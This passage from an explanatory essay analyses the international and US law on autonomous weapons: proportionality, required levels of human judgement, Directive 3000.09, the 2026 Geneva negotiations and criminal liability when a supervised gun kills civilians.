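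2. The rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to the attack, whoever or whatever carries out its steps.
3. People can make the necessary value judgements beforehand, for instance by setting how much civilian harm they would accept for a given kind of target.
4. An attack that complies with the rules is therefore lawful even if no person was involved when the weapon fired.

The law still limits how commanders may use autonomous weapons. Schmitt and Thurnher doubted that machines would soon be able to weigh military advantage by themselves. They also accepted that a commander must choose another weapon if it would achieve the same advantage with less harm to civilians. By the same reasoning, the law could sometimes require a commander to use the autonomous weapon.

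The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that the laws of war implicitly require human judgement in decisions to kill. Human Rights Watch makes a similar argument about proportionality, which lawyers commonly assess by asking what a reasonable commander would have done. There is no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage, and the advantage can change within minutes.

The radar in the valley shows how this could happen. At 01:30 the commander accepts a risk of two civilian deaths because the radar threatens a helicopter force. At 02:10 bad weather forces the helicopters to turn back, so destroying the radar that night would achieve very little. Two civilian deaths might now be excessive, but a weapon out of contact would still attack.

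Schmitt and Thurnher's side has a good reply, which is to set the limit on expected civilian harm at zero. If an attacker reasonably expects no harm to civilians, there is nothing to weigh against the military advantage. This would work over open sea, though the weapon would pass up some targets. It would work badly in a town, because the weapon's sensors may not show who is indoors.

The treaty's wording supports Schmitt and Thurnher on the general point. Proportionality depends on what the people launching an attack should expect, and they form that expectation before the weapon arrives. However, the expectation must be about a particular attack, and the treaty defines attacks only as "acts of violence against the adversary". The commander's judgement at 01:30 may cover everything the weapons do if the forty-minute search of the valley is one attack, but if each radar is a separate attack,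 nobody has judged any of them individually.

### McFarland's minimum

In *Minimum Levels of Human Intervention in Autonomous Attacks* (2022), the legal scholar Tim McFarland treats an autonomous weapon as equipment running software that people have written and installed, so the legal duties stay with people however complicated the software is. On this view, the minimum human role is whatever people must do to meet those duties in a given attack.

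On this approach, the minimum human role depends on how well commanders can foresee what the weapon will do. The commander of a ship in an empty sea may only need to switch on a gun that reliably recognises missiles. In the valley, a commander would need the survey, the map and the time limit. In a crowded town, a commander may be unable to foresee the attacks well enough without judging each one.

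The minimum also rises as information gets older. A commander who knows enough at 01:30 to authorise a search at 02:00 may not know enough to authorise one at noon.

This test is more useful than asking whether the law requires a human in the loop, because it explains why the answer varies. But it sets no figure for how predictable the weapon must be, and two honest commanders could reach different answers about the same valley. An officer's approval also doesn't help if the officer has only the weapon's label for the target to go on.

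### Reviewing the weapon before anyone uses it

Article 36 of the same treaty requires a state developing or acquiring a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers judge the weapon by how the armed force expects to use it, so they have to consider the human role. A gun might pass review for supervised defence at sea but fail for unsupervised defence beside an airport. If the reviewers assumed a supervisor would have half a minute for each target, their conclusion wouldn't cover a supervisor who later has less time because they have to watch six guns.

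States rarely publish their Article 36 reviews, and no international body checks them. Software updates after a review may also change how a weapon selects targets. A state could treat a large enough change as creating a new weapon, but Article 36 sets no threshold for this.

Deciding which components count as part of a weapon may also become harder. Governments at the Geneva talks agreed in September 2026 to describe a lethal autonomous weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the law scholar Aurel Sari, gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The old wording would probably have excluded the station because the battery can fire without it. Under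 the new wording, sensors and analysis software might count as parts of the weapon because they can contribute to an attack, and states might then have to review them.

That could be an improvement, since the mistake at Minab apparently began in a database. But the new wording would not have covered that strike, because a cruise missile aimed at fixed coordinates doesn't select its own target.

### The Pentagon's directive

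Directive 3000.09, which is American policy rather than international law, requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains that this means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. The directive therefore doesn't require anyone to approve each target, or even to supervise, and it doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons that attack people. An order like the one for the valley could satisfy the directive.

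The directive requires realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, controls that operators can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching the weapon on and off. Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior Pentagon officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review when there is an urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal review.

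The directive exempts some weapons from senior review, including many supervised ones:

| Weapon | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a target an operator has selected | No |
| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship or base against a sudden or mass missile attack | No |
| Supervised weapon that defends a deployed uncrewed vessel against objects | No |
| Supervised drone that hunts for enemy vehicles | Yes |
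| Loitering weapon that hunts for radars without supervision | Yes |

The exemptions for supervised weapons cover "materiel" targets, meaning objects rather than people. This spares established missile defences a lengthy process, which makes military sense because the crew may have no time to approve each shot. But a weapon meant only for objects can still kill people, as Patriot did in 2003 when it shot down two crewed jets while defending against missiles. Supervised defences have some of the best-documented failures of any autonomous weapon, so it seems odd to exempt new ones from senior review because of what they are meant to hit.

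The directive may soon change. Xinhua (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that President Trump signed a national security memorandum in June 2026 that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. By late September the government had not published a new version, so the 2023 text was still the public one.

Just Security's July 2026 article opposed overhauling the definitions, which matter because they determine which weapons get senior review. If the Pentagon widened "specific target group" to include any tank that might have belonged to a formation, a swarm searching for scattered tanks could count as semi-autonomous and avoid that review. The missing word "human" matters less because, as Sari (2026) notes, an operator is a person anyway.

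The Pentagon designated the AI supplier Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that its Claude models would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and an appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

### How the Geneva wording changed

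The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026 its expert group, the GGE on LAWS (for "lethal autonomous weapons systems"), worked on a draft that the Dutch chair revised after each round. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December 2025 version, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful. It listed measures such as a responsible chain of command, a way to deactivate the weapon in time or have it disable itself, and limits on targets, area and duration, but it didn't require anyone to be in or on the loop. Under the draft, states would also take steps against automation bias.

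The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair told delegates that the report still contained a description of the weapons, a statement that humanitarian law applies, a requirement for control and human judgement with measures for exercising them, precautions over the weapon's lifetime, and provisions on responsibility.

Oh (2026), in the South Korean magazine *Hankyoreh 21*, compared the report with the draft of June 2026 and found that these provisions had gone:

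- a ban on using a weapon if its users can't anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires;
- a requirement that the weapon be sufficiently predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable;
- a rule that the weapon may not substantially change its targets or mission without a person's action or approval;
- a limit on how many attacks it may carry out by itself;
- a commitment to review significant changes to existing weapons;
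- a commitment not to make, acquire or transfer weapons that nobody could use lawfully.

The wording also changed from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Pakistan had explained in 2025 that human judgement meant deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the civilian harm would be excessive and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. Human control meant being able to act on those judgements, such as by starting, stopping or changing an attack. Pakistan, Portugal and others objected that in the new order "human" no longer describes the control, so a machine might provide it. A gun programmed to stop firing at a set range could then arguably be under control without a person doing anything.

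The Washington Post reported that the United States and Russia pushed for major cuts to the text on the last day. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), these would have removed a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. That requirement was probably the closest the text came to putting a person in the loop, although someone could have met it by reviewing a list of targets hours before an attack. Xinhua's summary of the same report describes a closed meeting with the UN cameras off and no civil society observers. The Americans and Russians each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

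Some of the arguments for the cuts were reasonable. Israel wanted to keep the word "limited" but drop "anticipated" from the ban on uncontrollable effects. It argued that the law requires attackers to estimate harm reasonably from the information they have, and that battlefields are unpredictable. The United States called the ban redundant because another paragraph already required lawful use. Austria replied that the clause had long been in the draft without objection and fully reflected existing law.

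Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks with weapons whose effects attackers can't limit as the treaty requires. Israel is right that this rule doesn't mention anticipating those effects. But Austria has the better argument on substance, because attackers who can't anticipate a weapon's effects can't estimate whether the civilian harm will be excessive.

States had a similar dispute over predictability. Turkey said that absolute predictability was an unrealistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan agreed but said it was asking only for predictability, not absolute predictability. Russia, India and Israel complained that "traceable" and "explainable" were unclear, and a delegate from the University of Nottingham offered definitions the next day. Traceability, for example, meant recording and preserving what the weapon had received and done so that people could reconstruct it later. An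 investigator would need that record to find out why a gun fired.

The report isn't binding, so the cuts don't legalize anything that was unlawful. But they leave commanders and engineers with less guidance on how to comply and give the next round of talks a weaker starting point. Human Rights Watch nevertheless considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

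### The November conference

The convention's member states met in November to decide what to do with the report. Most wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen supported finishing in one year, but every decision needed consensus. According to Løvold, delegates weakened the proposal through the last night. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed the reference to prohibitions and restrictions.

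The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument. The legal news service Jurist reports that states will wait until it is drafted to decide whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward".

The United States and Russia both think existing law is sufficient. The United States favours voluntary norms, while Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions. Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that human control is important for complying with the law, but that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control. That position would let Russia describe almost any arrangement as human control, including launching a weapon that nobody can call back.

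Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Most participating governments maintained that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. The number of states ready to negotiate from the expert group's draft had risen from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. Austria had warned in September that another round of talks without a mandate to negotiate would settle nothing.

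The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also wants a binding treaty. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposes two additions to the draft, one of which would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which using such weapons would not seriously risk breaking the law, because they might attack civilians, as well as soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also warns that police might use them and that armed groups might acquire them.

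The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be carrying schoolchildren again by the time the weapon finds it. A tank is much less likely to stop being a lawful target. The December 2025 draft had restricted these weapons to "military objects", but that restriction was gone by July.

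The ICRC's proposed ban would extend an approach that states have already applied to mines. The 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines bans those that explode from "the presence, proximity or contact of a person", and the ICRC proposes nearly the same words for autonomous weapons. The treaty still allows mines that an operator detonates, so its members already require a person in the loop for one simple weapon. After the November conference, the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, and on 3 December its law blog published another call for the ban, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026).

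Løvold thinks that states serious about new rules will have to pursue them outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Supporters of the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did this when that convention failed to deliver what they wanted. A separate treaty could be stricter than anything Russia or the United States would accept in Geneva, but it would bind only the states that joined. Neither Russia nor the United States has joined the mine or cluster munition treaties.

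### When a supervisor fails to stop the gun

Suppose a supervised gun protects an army base from attack drones. A light aircraft with four civilians aboard strays off course, and the gun classifies it as a drone. The supervisor has 25 seconds to stop the attack. A second screen shows that the aircraft is transmitting a civilian code, but the supervisor does nothing, and the gun kills all four.

Whether the supervisor has committed a crime depends largely on why they did nothing.

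| Why the supervisor did nothing | Possible criminal liability |
|---|---|
| Recognised a civilian aircraft and wanted it destroyed | The war crime of attacking civilians |
| Suspected that it was civilian and took the risk | A war crime under some tests but probably not at the International Criminal Court; perhaps manslaughter under national law |
| Was not paying attention | No war crime, but perhaps dereliction of duty under military law |
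| Had no working second screen and reasonably believed the gun's label | Probably none |

The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. The accused must have meant to cause the result or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events, which the court's judges have interpreted as near certainty. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a lower threshold. In 2003 it convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo, and held that a reckless attack on civilians could count as "wilful", but a merely negligent one could not.

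Even in the worst case, the supervisor's failure to act would be a problem for prosecutors, because the court's statute has no general rule on crimes by omission. Prosecutors could argue that the supervisor had a legal duty to cancel the attack and chose not to, but the defence could reply that failing to stop an attack is different from directing one. An officer who had approved the same attack would have no such defence, because approving an attack is an act. Whether the weapon attacks by default can therefore affect who is guilty of a crime.

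The commander who put the gun in automatic mode might also be liable. Under command responsibility, military commanders are liable for crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a much lower threshold than intent. But the doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate. A gun can't commit one, and a supervisor who was only inattentive hasn't committed a war crime.

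Prosecutors could instead charge the commander for deciding to use the gun. Suppose tests had shown that it confused light aircraft with drones, and the commander switched it on anyway, with a 1 in 200 chance that it would hit a civilian aircraft that night. That may well be reckless, but a hit was far from certain, so it would probably not be a war crime at the International Criminal Court. A national military court might still convict the commander of a lesser offence. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* adds that commanders might be unable to foresee what an autonomous weapon would do, which would make even "should have known" hard to prove.

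The gun's makers are even harder to hold responsible. An engineer might face charges at home for hiding the test results, but probably committed no crime if they reported the results and left the choice to the army. Families could sue the company for damages, but Human Rights Watch points out that American defence contractors generally have immunity for the design of weapons, and that many victims lack the money or access to courts to bring a case.

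That leaves the state, which is responsible for what its armed forces do and must pay compensation if they break the laws of war, even if no individual is guilty of a crime. But a mistaken attack isn't automatically a violation. If the army had tested the gun well, staffed it properly and reasonably believed it was shooting at a drone, it may have complied with the law even though it killed four civilians. The December 2025 draft would have required states to have effective ways of investigating possible violations. An investigation is the families' best chance of learning whether the mistake was reasonable, but the army would probably conduct it itself.

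These gaps are not new. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, that its crew had mistaken for another building, killing 42 people. US Central Command disciplined 16 people but concluded that the attack was not a war crime, because nobody had meant to attack a hospital. Investigators could at least ask the crew what they had believed about the building. With the supervised gun, perhaps nobody had formed any belief about the aircraft before the gun hit it.

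The law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed in 2016 that states should pay for serious violations of humanitarian law by autonomous weapons even when no person is at fault. Many countries apply a similar rule to dangerous civilian activities such as blasting. Her proposal would compensate some families without requiring proof that anyone was at fault, and it would give armies a financial reason to test their weapons and staff them well. It would cover the light aircraft only if a reasonable mistake counted as a violation.
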